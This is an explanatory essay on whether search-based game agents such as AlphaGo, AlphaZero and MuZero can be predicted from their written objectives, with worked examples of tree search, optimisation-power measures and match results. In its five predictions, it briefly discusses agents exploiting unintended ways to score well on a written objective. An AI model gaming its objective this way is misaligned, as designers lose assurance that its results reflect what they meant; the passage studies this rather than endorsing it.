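# Search-based game agents as tests of predicting an AI by its goal

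## What does it mean to predict an agent by its goal?

Someone using the controller model assumes that an agent steers its surroundings towards outcomes that rank high under some objective, and predicts that one of those outcomes will happen. The prediction doesn't cover which actions the agent will take to get there. People reason this way about one another every day. Writers on AI safety adopted the model because it seems to work even when a machine outperforms its makers and nobody can work out its individual actions beforehand.

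Programs that play board games are an unusually good test of predicting an agent by its goal. The best known are AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016; AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself; MuZero, which reached a similar standard without being given the rules to plan with; and KataGo, an open-source Go program. The designers of all four wrote down the objective in advance (broadly, the expected result of the game), and the programs search for moves that achieve it. For most AI systems, the objective is uncertain. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the effective one is whatever the agent's behaviour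 in fact maximises. With a Go program, the observer already has a written objective and can ask directly how much of the behaviour follows from it.

### Knowing the result but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, explains the idea with a chess example in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He does not know what moves Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, would make against a lesser grandmaster, whom he calls Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two men apart by their moves, so his guess for either player's next move is the best move he can find himself. Believing that Kasparov is the better player therefore changes none of his predictions about moves. It does change his prediction about the final position, which he expects to be a win for Kasparov. An enormous number of positions would fit that prediction,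 but a draw or a win for Mr. G would falsify it. The better Yudkowsky thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on a Kasparov win.

His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He has no idea which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he can predict before getting into the car that they will arrive, and he would predict the same if the friend lived across town. An astronomer who wants to know where a planet will be next year usually runs a model forward step by step, which also gives every position along the way. The passenger can predict the destination without predicting the route or knowing the starting point, but he does need to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the roads.

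Where an agent steers and how well it steers are separate questions, so evidence that a system is capable doesn't show what it is steering towards. *Steering systems* illustrates the difference with Stockfish, a leading chess program that users can set to various strengths. Stockfish steers towards a won game at both level 1 and level 9, but it is much better at getting there at level 9. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that two very good predictors of the same events will tend to agree, because there is only one reality to be right about, whereas two very good steerers may pursue opposite ends, like generals on the two sides of a war.

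*Relative Abstracted Agency* calls predicting an agent by its goal "terminalizing" and puts it at one end of a spectrum of ways to model an agent, with full simulation at the other.

### Vingean uncertainty

Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for an observer being less sure of a capable agent's exact actions and more sure of their result. The term is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character. An editor rejected it, saying that nobody could write such a story.

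IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, according to the lecture notes *Chess and Informatics*. Its programmers knew the criterion by which it chose its moves, but they could not predict the moves themselves. Anyone who could predict them exactly could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves, and the programmers could not play at that level. Yampolskiy (2019) offers a formal proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans. The controller model also requires that people can predict the system's results, which a proof of unpredictability does not establish.

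Deep Blue's next move is unpredictable only in practice, for a person without machine help. Anyone with the code and enough paper could in principle compute it by hand. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also limits the unpredictability to domains too complicated for perfect play. An adult who knows noughts and crosses will not be surprised by a perfect player's moves, and the perfect player can do no better than draw against them.

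Unpredictability alone is not a sign of skill, since dice are unpredictable too. Arbital distinguishes skilled from random play with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. On each turn, the observer writes down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make. Even an observer with no idea which of twenty legal moves Deep Blue will choose can assign 5% to each. RandomBlue then draws its move at random according to those probabilities. The observer therefore has identical expectations about each player's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance of beating RandomBlue.

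The difference is clearest after an unlikely move. Suppose the observer gives three candidate moves probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. One of the first two gives a 0.70 chance of winning and the other 0.60, and the observer thinks the first move is probably the better one. The third looks like a blunder that leaves a 0.20 chance of winning, but there is a 0.01 probability that it starts a deep combination with a 0.95 chance of winning. Suppose also that Deep Blue always finds the best move, so the three probabilities are the observer's odds on which move is best. To isolate the effect of this one move, suppose the same substitute finishes the game no matter who made the move.

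Before Deep Blue moves, the observer puts its side's chance of winning at 0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 0.95, or about 0.70. Deep Blue then plays the third move, which it would do only if the combination were really there, so the forecast rises to 0.95. For RandomBlue the forecast starts a little lower, at about 0.65, because the random draw will often pick the weaker of the two sound moves. Suppose RandomBlue plays the third move too. The draw didn't depend on the position's merits, so the observer learns nothing about any hidden combination. The estimated chance of winning after that move is still 0.99 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.95, or about 0.21, and the forecast falls to that figure. The move had the same prior probability for both players, but it raised the forecast for Deep Blue by 25 points and lowered the forecast for RandomBlue by 44.

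Identical beliefs about every move can go with different beliefs about the result, even though the moves determine the result, because the observer is not logically omniscient, according to Arbital. The rules of chess fix the consequences of every move, but nobody can trace them all. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in terms of information. They argue that a stronger player knows more truths about the space of possible games, so an observer learns about that space from the player's surprising moves, but learns about a random number generator when the generator makes a surprising move.

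The example depends heavily on the assumption that Deep Blue never errs. Suppose instead that when the third move really is a blunder, Deep Blue still plays it one time in a hundred. Then a blunder and a brilliancy are about equally likely explanations of the move, and the forecast falls from 0.70 to about 0.58. With these numbers, the forecast would stay at 0.70 if the error rate were roughly one in two hundred. A surprising move should raise the forecast only if the agent makes such blunders less often than it plays strong moves the observer has overlooked. A program may meet that condition in most positions and fail it badly in a few.

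### Measuring how hard an agent steers

Yudkowsky also proposed a way to put a number on steering. In *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*, both from 2008, he ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, takes the share of them that are at least as good as the one the agent reached, and converts that share to bits:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

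If an agent reaches the second best of eight outcomes, two of the eight are at least as good as the one it reached, which gives −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. Reaching the best outcome would give 3 bits. Each extra bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good, so 20 bits corresponds to reaching about the top one in a million.

Counting outcomes equally is rarely sensible outside toy cases. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such measures, therefore replaces the count with a default distribution, which gives the probability of doing at least this well if the agent had not acted or had taken some default action. The score depends heavily on the default. If the default is a player equal to the opponent, a single win at Go has a probability of one half and scores 1 bit, and ten wins in a row score 10 bits. If the default is a player who makes random legal moves against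 a professional, and who might win less than once in a million games, one win scores about 20 bits or more. Either default is valid, but scores based on different defaults cannot be compared.

Another complaint is that the measure uses only the order of outcomes, so second place out of three earns the same score whether it is nearly as good as first or barely better than last. The review considers several repairs that account for how much better one outcome is than another, and finds a fault in each. A commenter on the review imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the scores would be very different. For measuring game programs in practice, the measure has little advantage over the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two players' ratings implies an expected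 score. A 200-point lead, for instance, implies about 76%.

Describing something by its goal can add nothing to a plain description of what it does. One can always say that a coin that comes up heads every time wants heads, but this adds nothing to "it comes up heads". In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky tests whether stating an agent's goal and power shortens the description of what happens next, even after counting the length of that statement, and whether no simpler mechanical account does as well. The case for talking about goals is strongest when the agent's path is hard to predict but its end point is easy to predict. Later researchers built formal measures on a similar idea. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes one that draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett and scores an agent's goal-directedness by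 how well a proposed utility function predicts its behaviour.

Predicting an agent by its goal can be circular, because an observer with enough freedom in choosing the agent's preferences can present any behaviour as the successful pursuit of them. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively at all. A written objective removes most of the observer's freedom to choose. If a Go program's written objective is to win, an observer can't explain a loss by deciding afterwards that the program preferred to lose.

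### Search, amortisation and two senses of "control"

Agents differ in when they optimise. In Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge distinguishes direct optimisers, which compare the options against an objective each time a situation arises, from amortised optimisers, which learn a function from situations to responses in advance and then apply it. They are called "amortised" because the heavy computation of training is spread over every later use. A search-based agent is a direct optimiser. The classic example is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations each time it chooses a move. An amortised policy goes from position to move without comparing options this way. AlphaGo and its successors are hybrids, in which trained networks suggest moves and estimate positions, and a search builds on their output. *Unsound Search with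 Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares a network with and without search in the card game Legends of Code and Magic. With search, the agent won 51.35% of 10,000 games against the champion program ByteRL without knowing ByteRL's deck, while the same network playing its own top choice without search won 26.8%. Millidge expects the two kinds of optimiser to differ in safety as well as in strength.

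A second distinction, independent of the first, is between selection and control. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* uses "control" more narrowly than the controller model, in which a controller is anything that steers towards an outcome, whatever goes on inside it. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each and output only the best, as an algorithm does when it tests thousands of designs in turn. A control process gets a single run. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which follows only one path, so every adjustment counts. A thermostat is also a control process, since it steers a room's temperature without comparing alternatives.

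A chess program is both a control process and a selection process in Demski's sense. It is a control process in the game, since it cannot take moves back, but it chooses each move by running a selection process over imagined continuations. The distinction matters for measuring optimisation power because only a selection process has an explicit list of options to compare its output with. A control process follows a single path, so somebody has to decide what other outcomes were possible. The distinction also matters for prediction, because the program's selection can be no better than its model of the game, while the result depends on the actual board. An agent can search thoroughly, choose the move it rates highest, and lose because its estimate was wrong.

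### Five predictions

If the controller model is right about game-playing agents, at least five things should be true of them. Each could turn out false.

1. The stronger agent gets its outcome. Strength here has to come from earlier results, or the prediction is empty. Given a rating gap, the stronger side should win about as often as the gap implies, whatever openings or styles its opponents try. A single defeat is compatible with that, unless the forecast was a certainty. A long run of results well below the implied score would count against it, and so would a method by which much weaker players could win again and again.

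2. Its surprising moves tend to be good. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* states the ideal: an efficient agent, relative to some observer, never makes a mistake that the observer can predict. An amateur should treat a modern chess program that way and conclude, when it makes an unexpected move, that the move is better than it looks or the expected one worse. Arbital does not extend this to grandmasters with hours to think, and *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes Stockfish taking a drawn position for a winning one, even though no human can beat it over a game. The prediction is thus about averages. It fails if later analysis by stronger players or programs finds that the moves observers thought unlikely were usually worse than the moves they expected, or if people can say beforehand what kind of error the agent will make. Surprise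 without good results is no evidence for the model, because, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes, a program may baffle people merely by searching where they do not look, while being less competent than they are.

3. It is indifferent to what its objective omits. If only winning counts, then the margin of victory, the elegance of the play and the length of the game should matter to the choice of move only so far as they affect the chance of winning. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* puts this as a test: an unaided human should find no class of moves that a strong engine favours for reasons apart from their winningness. A habit left over from training is harmless to the prediction if it costs nothing. What would damage it is a habit the agent pays for, such as regularly accepting a lower chance of winning in exchange for a bigger margin.

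4. It finds exploits. An exploit is a way of scoring well on the written objective, or of beating an opponent, that the designers did not intend or foresee. An agent that ranks options by the written objective has no reason to pass one over. The evidence against would be an agent that kept to the intended way of playing although an unintended and better-scoring one lay within reach of its search. An exploit too deep for the search to find proves nothing either way. On a board the gap between what designers write and what they mean is usually small. Outside such artificial settings, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, there is very little chance of specifying human objectives completely and correctly.

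5. More search brings better results. If the search is what steers, then a larger search budget (more simulations or more thinking time per move) should make the agent stronger, even if each doubling adds less than the last. Strength that stayed flat as the budget grew would suggest that the trained networks were doing the steering. Strength that fell would be worse for the model, and it is a real possibility. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reviews work from the 1980s onwards on artificial games in which looking further ahead leads to worse decisions. The effect is most pronounced where each position offers many moves, where neighbouring positions differ widely in value, and where the evaluation is coarse. It is not widespread in real games, although researchers have found it in certain sub-games of chess and in variants of the board game kalah.

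## How do AlphaZero and MuZero choose a move?

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, as a policy network does, and a single number estimating the expected result of the game, as a value network does. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) scores a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. Examples are easier to follow on a scale from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

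AlphaZero uses the network's two outputs to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which picks the move. The network could also pick a move without the search, by taking the one with the highest probability.

### One move, step by step

The search builds a tree whose root is the position on the board. Each branch is a move, and it leads to the position that the move would produce. For every move a from a position s, the program stores three numbers:

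- P(s, a), the prior, is the probability that the network gave the move before any search.
- N(s, a), the visit count, is the number of simulations that have gone through the move.
- Q(s, a), the move's value, is the average evaluation of the positions those simulations reached.

A simulation is one trip down the tree and back. It usually stops long before the end of the game. The first step is selection: at each position on the way down, the program takes the move with the highest score under a formula that Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, write as

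score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The sum under the square root is the number of visits to all moves b from that position. The first term favours moves that have led to good positions so far. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves with a high prior, shrinks as a move is visited more, and grows slowly as the search visits other moves. The constant c sets the weight of the bonus.

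Selection continues until the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The program then expands the tree by adding that position, which it works out from the rules of the game. The network evaluates the new position once, and the program stores the move probabilities as priors for later simulations and keeps the value. If the game has ended there, the program uses the actual result instead of an estimate. Finally, in the backup step, the program retraces the path to the root, adds one to the visit count of every move along it and includes the new value in each move's average. It flips the value's sign at each level because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

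When the search budget runs out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits from the root, not the one with the highest estimated value. A move with a value of 0.90 after a single visit may owe that figure to one bad evaluation, whereas a value of 0.56 after 700 visits is an average of many evaluations and so is more reliable. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, explains that choosing by visit count is less sensitive to outliers.

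The averaging sets AlphaZero apart from older chess engines, such as the version of Stockfish it played, which assume each side plays its best move and pass the value of that line up the tree. Suppose the opponent has two replies to a move, one worth 0.90 to AlphaZero and the other worth 0.20. A conventional engine would value the move at 0.20. AlphaZero's average would be 0.55 if both replies had equal numbers of visits. But the selection rule also picks the opponent's moves, from the opponent's side, so the stronger reply soon gets more visits. Once it has 90 of 100 visits, the average is down to 0.27. In their 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits neural networks because their errors tend to cancel out over a large subtree, while a conventional search carries the largest error up to the root.

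The preferred line can change as the tree grows. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), the later journal version of the AlphaZero work, shows a search from a game against Stockfish at stages between a hundred and a million simulations. AlphaZero examined one pawn move, c6, but eventually played another, d5. It searched about 60,000 positions per second in that match, against Stockfish's 60 million, and depended on its network to direct the search to the right lines.

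### When the prior is low

The network's priors determine which moves the search examines first, and a low prior can keep a move out of the search for a long time. Suppose c is 1.5 and an unvisited move has a value of 0, as in the description of MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). Move A has a prior of 0.60 and keeps a value of 0.50 however often the search visits it. Move B has a prior of 0.01. The other moves are poor enough that nearly all the simulations go to A.

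After N simulations, A's score is 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.60 × √N / (1 + N), and B's is 0 + 1.5 × 0.01 × √N.

| Simulations so far | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.589 | 0.150 |
| 400 | 0.545 | 0.300 |
| 800 | 0.532 | 0.424 |
| 1,229 | 0.5257 | 0.5259 |

Move B gets its first visit only after about 1,200 simulations. Until then, the search has no information about B beyond the network's prior, so it treats B the same whether it is a blunder or the best move. The delay grows roughly with the inverse square of the prior. B would get its first visit after about 20 simulations with a prior of 0.10, and after about 112,000 with a prior of 0.001.

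One visit may not be enough for AlphaZero to choose B. If B is a sacrifice that pays off ten moves later, the network may value the resulting position at only 0.20, and the search then won't visit B again until about 1,830 simulations. Even if the first visit instead returns 0.90 and later visits confirm it, AlphaZero won't play B until it has more visits than A, which takes about 2,460 simulations in total. Grill and colleagues identify this delay as a weakness of choosing by visit counts, along with the large number of simulations some moves need before the search tries them even once.

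This delay matters more when the search runs fewer simulations. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training, so a move like B would normally get no visits. At 60,000 positions per second, the search reaches B in about a fiftieth of a second, so the delay at the root hardly matters in a match with minutes to think. But the same formula applies at every position in the tree. If the opponent's strongest reply three moves ahead has a prior of 0.01, the search has to visit that position about 1,200 times before it tries the reply, but most positions deep in the tree get only a few visits.

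The figure of 1,200 also depends on valuing unvisited moves as certain losses. If they started at 0.50 instead, B would get its first visit after about 60 simulations. With MuZero's published constants, where the exploration factor starts at 1.25 and rises slowly, the first visit would come at around 1,500. A low prior thus delays a good move without ruling it out. The best-known example of an unlikely move that AlphaGo still played is move 37 against Lee Sedol. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that AlphaGo's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000.

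### Self-play as a loop

AlphaZero's network starts with random parameters, so its first priors and values are worthless. The program then plays games against itself and runs a search before every move. During training, it picks moves at random in proportion to their visit counts instead of always taking the most visited one, which gives more varied games. Every position produces one training example with three parts: the position itself, the share of visits that each move received (π), and the final result of the game (z). Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

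l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the gap between the network's value v and the actual result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match the search's visit shares. For example, if the search gave 70% of its visits to one move and 30% to another, this term would be 0.69 for a network that gave each move 50%, and 0.61, the lowest possible, for one that matched the search's shares. The third term penalises large parameters to limit overfitting. Its constant c is separate from the c in the selection formula.

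*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains why this loop makes progress in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, which learned Go without human games. The search usually finds much stronger moves than the network's raw probabilities would, so training the network to copy the search improves the network. The better network then guides a stronger search in the next round of games. Training the network's values on the results of those games keeps them tied to winning and losing. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused greedily on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 70 hours, its games were closely balanced and involved several battles at once.

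In the previous section's terms, the policy half of the network is an amortised policy that condenses millions of earlier searches. When AlphaZero searches in a new position, it does direct optimisation, guided by what the network learned from those searches.

The loop can also cause the search to keep overlooking a good move. A move that gets no visits has a share of zero in π, so training pushes its prior down, and the next search is even less likely to try it. To counter this, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root during training, which occasionally gives an unlikely move a visit. It adds no noise deeper in the tree, but a position there can become the root of a later search if a game reaches it.

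The value output estimates the result of games between copies of the program, which is more specific than "the chance of winning". Dean makes a similar point about the original AlphaGo. Ideally, its value network would have learned the chance of winning against the strongest possible opponent, but nobody has direct data on that, so it learned how often one of AlphaGo's own policies won when playing itself.

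### What changes when MuZero learns the rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game in three places. They determine which position follows an imagined move, which moves are legal, and when an imagined game is over. MuZero replaces all three with a model that it learns from experience. The model has three functions, which Schrittwieser and colleagues write as follows:

- The representation function, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t), turns what the program has observed so far, such as recent board positions or screen images, into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
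- The dynamics function, (r^k, s^k) = g(s^(k−1), a^k), takes a hidden state and an imagined move and returns the next hidden state, along with any immediate reward.
- The prediction function, (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k), gives move probabilities and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

To choose a move, MuZero encodes the real position once with h. It then searches much as AlphaZero does, but uses g to step from one imagined state to the next and f to evaluate each state it reaches.

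In training, MuZero takes a stretch of a game it has played, encodes the position at the start, and runs the model forward through the five moves that were played next. At each step, the loss compares the predicted move probabilities with the search's visit shares, the predicted value with the game's result, and the predicted reward with the reward received. No term in the loss requires the hidden state to resemble a board, so it can leave out anything that does not help with those three predictions. MuZero also learned Atari video games, where the objective is total points, with later points counting slightly less. In those games, the value estimates that total instead of the chance of winning.

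Because MuZero learns the rules, the real position at the root of the search tree is the only one where it can check which moves are legal. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network having learned to give illegal moves very low probabilities. It also can't detect the end of an imagined game, so the search can continue past it. The model therefore learns in training to keep predicting the same result after a game has finished.

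In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained small versions of MuZero on two board games and three Atari games. To see what the searches contained, they added a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures. In 9×9 Go and in Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins, the pictures were accurate for the first few imagined moves and blurred by the twentieth. One Gomoku search tree included a stone placed on an occupied point and a line in which White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The model's value still showed a win for Black after White's five, and values generally stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

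An inaccurate model can still support good play if its errors average out. Guei and colleagues found that in Go, values averaged over many imagined steps were much more accurate than single values, because the model overrated some states and underrated others. In Pong, averaging made no difference. They also argue mathematically that the search still converges on the best move, provided the average error shrinks towards zero. A model that consistently overrated one kind of position would break that condition, and a larger search would then only reinforce the mistake. Very large searches did lower the scores in two of the Atari games.

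### How literally the controller model applies

The controller model almost describes the code of these programs. The rules of the game define the objective, and the designers wrote it into the training procedure as the result z. To choose a move, the program generates possible futures, estimates the objective for each one, and searches moves with higher estimates more.

The description is still inexact, because the program maximises an estimate, which can be wrong. When AlphaGo's value network was first trained on complete human games, it memorised their results, and its error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues largely solved this problem by training on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, which brought both errors to about 0.23. Some error remained, and a search for high values tends to favour positions that the network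 overrates. The search can correct such a mistake only by looking far enough ahead to reach positions that the network evaluates more accurately.

AlphaZero's search also uses the program's own network and selection formula to choose the opponent's moves, so it has no representation of a weak opponent or one with particular habits. It gives a move no extra value for setting a trap that the program can see through, even against a player who would fall into it. It is also slow to examine a strong reply to which the network assigns a low probability, even if this opponent plays that reply often. The program steers towards positions that would win against a player like itself, and these usually win against other players too.

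AlphaGo resigns when it estimates its chance of winning at below 10%. Resigning cannot improve that chance, so a program that only maximised it would play on. The designers added the resignation rule separately, and the search does not compare resigning with other moves.

A more serious challenge comes from an experiment in which AlphaGo's designers removed its components one at a time. The original AlphaGo had a policy network, which learned to predict the moves of strong human players, and a separate value network, which learned to predict the winner. It also used rollouts, in which a fast and fairly crude policy plays a game to the end, and gave equal weight to the rollout result and the value network's estimate. Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo, each with five seconds per move on the same kind of machine. The versions without the policy network took their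 priors from a much simpler policy based on small patterns of stones.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Simple policy, value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Simple policy and value network | 1,655 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |
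| Simple policy and rollouts | 1,457 |

Replacing AlphaGo's policy network lowered the program's Elo rating by 813 points, more than removing the value network (474) or the rollouts (713). This is puzzling if AlphaGo is a utility maximiser, because the policy network was trained to imitate human moves rather than to win, while the value network and rollouts estimate the chance of winning.

Removing only the value network or only the rollouts understates how much the objective matters, because both estimate who will win and each can partly stand in for the other. Removing both, along with the search that uses them, leaves only the policy network and lowers the rating by 1,373 points.

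Speed is the simplest of several possible explanations for the rest. The policy network ranks every legal move in one pass, whereas the value network would need a separate pass for each move, and a Go position has about 250. If speed explains all of the remaining difference, a version with the simple policy should catch up when given enough extra time. The tournament didn't test this, because it gave every version the same amount of time.

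A second explanation is that the moves most worth examining are often different from the moves that look best. A good search should check kinds of move that usually fail but are occasionally brilliant. AlphaGo's designers found some evidence for this. They trained a policy by self-play that beat their human-imitating policy in more than 80% of games, yet the search worked better with the weaker, imitating policy. They suggest that people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while training to win concentrates on a single best move. The value network, however, worked better when it was based on the stronger self-play policy.

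The policy network may also protect the search from errors in the value estimates. If the value network overrates a strange position, a prior based on human play makes the search less likely to explore moves that lead to it. The tournament did not test this directly, but it did show that combining two sources of evaluation helps. The version with both the value network and rollouts won at least 95% of its games against versions with only one of them.

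In each of these explanations, the policy network helps a program with limited time and imperfect estimates compare futures better, so none of them implies that comparing futures is a bad way to choose a move. The puzzle is also smaller for AlphaZero, because its policy learns from searches aimed at winning. But even AlphaZero does not simply maximise its estimated value, because the priors affect how it divides its visits among moves.

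Grill and colleagues worked out what AlphaZero's search approximately maximises. They showed that the visit shares track the solution of a regularised optimisation problem, meaning one that includes a penalty as well as a goal:

π̄ = argmax over y of [ Σ_a q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(p, y) ]

Here y is any way of dividing visits among the moves, q(a) is the search's current value for move a, and p is the network's prior. The first term is the average value under that division. KL(p, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far y departs from p. The weight λ is c√N / (m + N), where N is the number of simulations and m is the number of legal moves. λ falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so the prior has less influence as the search goes on.

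Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, c is again 1.5, and the search already has accurate values: 0.50 for A, 0.30 for most other moves, and 0.60 for B, the best move, which has a prior of only 0.01. At 100 simulations, the solution gives A 65% of the visits and B only 20%, so the program would play A even though it estimates a higher value for B. B's share rises to 63% at 800 simulations and 89% at 10,000.

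In practice B would do worse than this, because the formula has no accurate value for an unvisited move. Grill and colleagues proved that the visit shares come close to the solution when the solution stays fixed. In that case, with 30 moves and 800 simulations, no move's share would be off by more than about 3.5 percentage points. In a real search, the values change as the search runs, which moves the solution, so the shares lag behind it.

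They also tested a version of the algorithm that uses the exact solution instead of visit counts when it searches, acts and trains. On the Atari game Ms. Pacman, this version did much better than a scaled-down MuZero at five simulations per move, but only slightly better at 50. Most of the gain at five simulations came from training the network on a better target. This fits their analysis, because visit counts approximate the exact solution poorly when there are few visits.

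AlphaZero's choice is a compromise between its current estimate of the objective and the moves its earlier searches favoured, and more simulations shift the balance towards the objective. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that a search of this type converges on perfect play with unlimited simulations. AlphaZero's tree would then extend to finished games, where the rules give the result, so errors in the network and assumptions about the opponent would not matter. No real search comes close to this in Go, where the full tree has about 10^360 positions by Dean's estimate. MuZero might not reach perfect play even with unlimited simulations, because its imagined games never reach a result supplied by the rules. More search brings it closer to perfect play in the game its model has learned, which may differ from the real one.

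## Could people foresee who would win?

The first prediction is that the stronger agent will win, whatever openings its opponents try. AlphaZero's match against Stockfish is a good test of this prediction because DeepMind ran it twice under different conditions.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

In 2017, AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It played white in 25 of its wins.

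Chess programmers objected that the conditions had hampered Stockfish. Both programs had exactly one minute for every move, so Stockfish could not save time on easy moves and spend it on hard ones. It ran 64 threads but had only 1 GB for its hash table, which stores positions it has already analysed. It also had no opening book (a library of prepared first moves) and was not the newest version.

The later journal article by Silver and colleagues reports a 1,000-game match that dealt with most of these objections. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move and could divide the time as it liked. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won separate matches against the newest development version of Stockfish, against Stockfish with a strong opening book, and from the opening positions used in the 2016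 championship. The hardware objection can't be fully answered, because AlphaZero ran on specialised chips that Stockfish cannot use, but AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

The Elo system turns results like these into forecasts. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a draw counting as half a point. In the first match AlphaZero scored 28 + 72/2 = 64 points out of 100. Solving the formula for D gives 400 × log₁₀(0.64/0.36), a lead of about 100 points. The forecast for the second match would therefore have been 640 points out of 1,000. AlphaZero actually scored 574.5, which corresponds to a lead of only 52 points. The forecast named the right winner and overstated the margin by more than chance would usually produce, so the fairer conditions probably did help Stockfish.

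For the other two games, the first match's result was a closer forecast of the second's. In shogi, AlphaZero won 90 of 100 games against the champion program Elmo in the first match and 91.2% in the second. In Go, it won 60 of 100 games against AlphaGo Zero in the first match and 61% in the second.

An expected score is different from a chance of winning. In Yudkowsky's example, a draw would falsify the forecast that Kasparov wins. By that standard, the forecast "AlphaZero will win" was wrong in 84.5% of the games in the second chess match, while "AlphaZero will not lose" was right in 99.4%. Two programs that hardly ever blunder will draw most of their games, so a forecast for a single chess game has to allow for a draw even when one side is clearly better.

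### Strength and thinking time

The fifth prediction is that more search improves results. When Silver and colleagues rated the programs at several thinking times, AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish or Elmo did.

In the journal article, AlphaZero won 46% of its shogi games against Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time, and 91.2% with equal time. If those win rates are treated as scores, AlphaZero went from 28 Elo points below Elmo to about 406 above it. The hundredfold increase in time is between six and seven doublings, so each doubling added roughly 65 points on average. The network was the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from the search.

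The network also contributed a lot to AlphaZero's strength. With the shorter thinking time, AlphaZero examined about one position for every 40,000 Elmo did, yet the two played almost equally well.

### What the goal adds to the track record

The Elo formula doesn't take goals into account, so anyone could have made the forecasts above from past scores without considering what AlphaZero was trying to achieve. This raises the question of what the controller model contributes.

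Knowing an AI's goal can help people predict how it will perform in conditions that its record does not cover. A player with a high rating might have memorised a few good openings and be mediocre elsewhere. But if AlphaZero wins because it searches for a win from any position, it should keep its advantage when the starting position changes. It did so from both the 12 most popular human openings and the championship positions. The championship positions are better evidence because other people chose them and many favour one side, whereas AlphaZero had often played the human openings in training.

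Knowing the objective would also matter if somebody changed it. Suppose DeepMind had reversed the sign of the game result and retrained AlphaZero. Its old rating would then be a very poor guide to its results, but someone who read the new objective could correctly infer that it was trying to lose.

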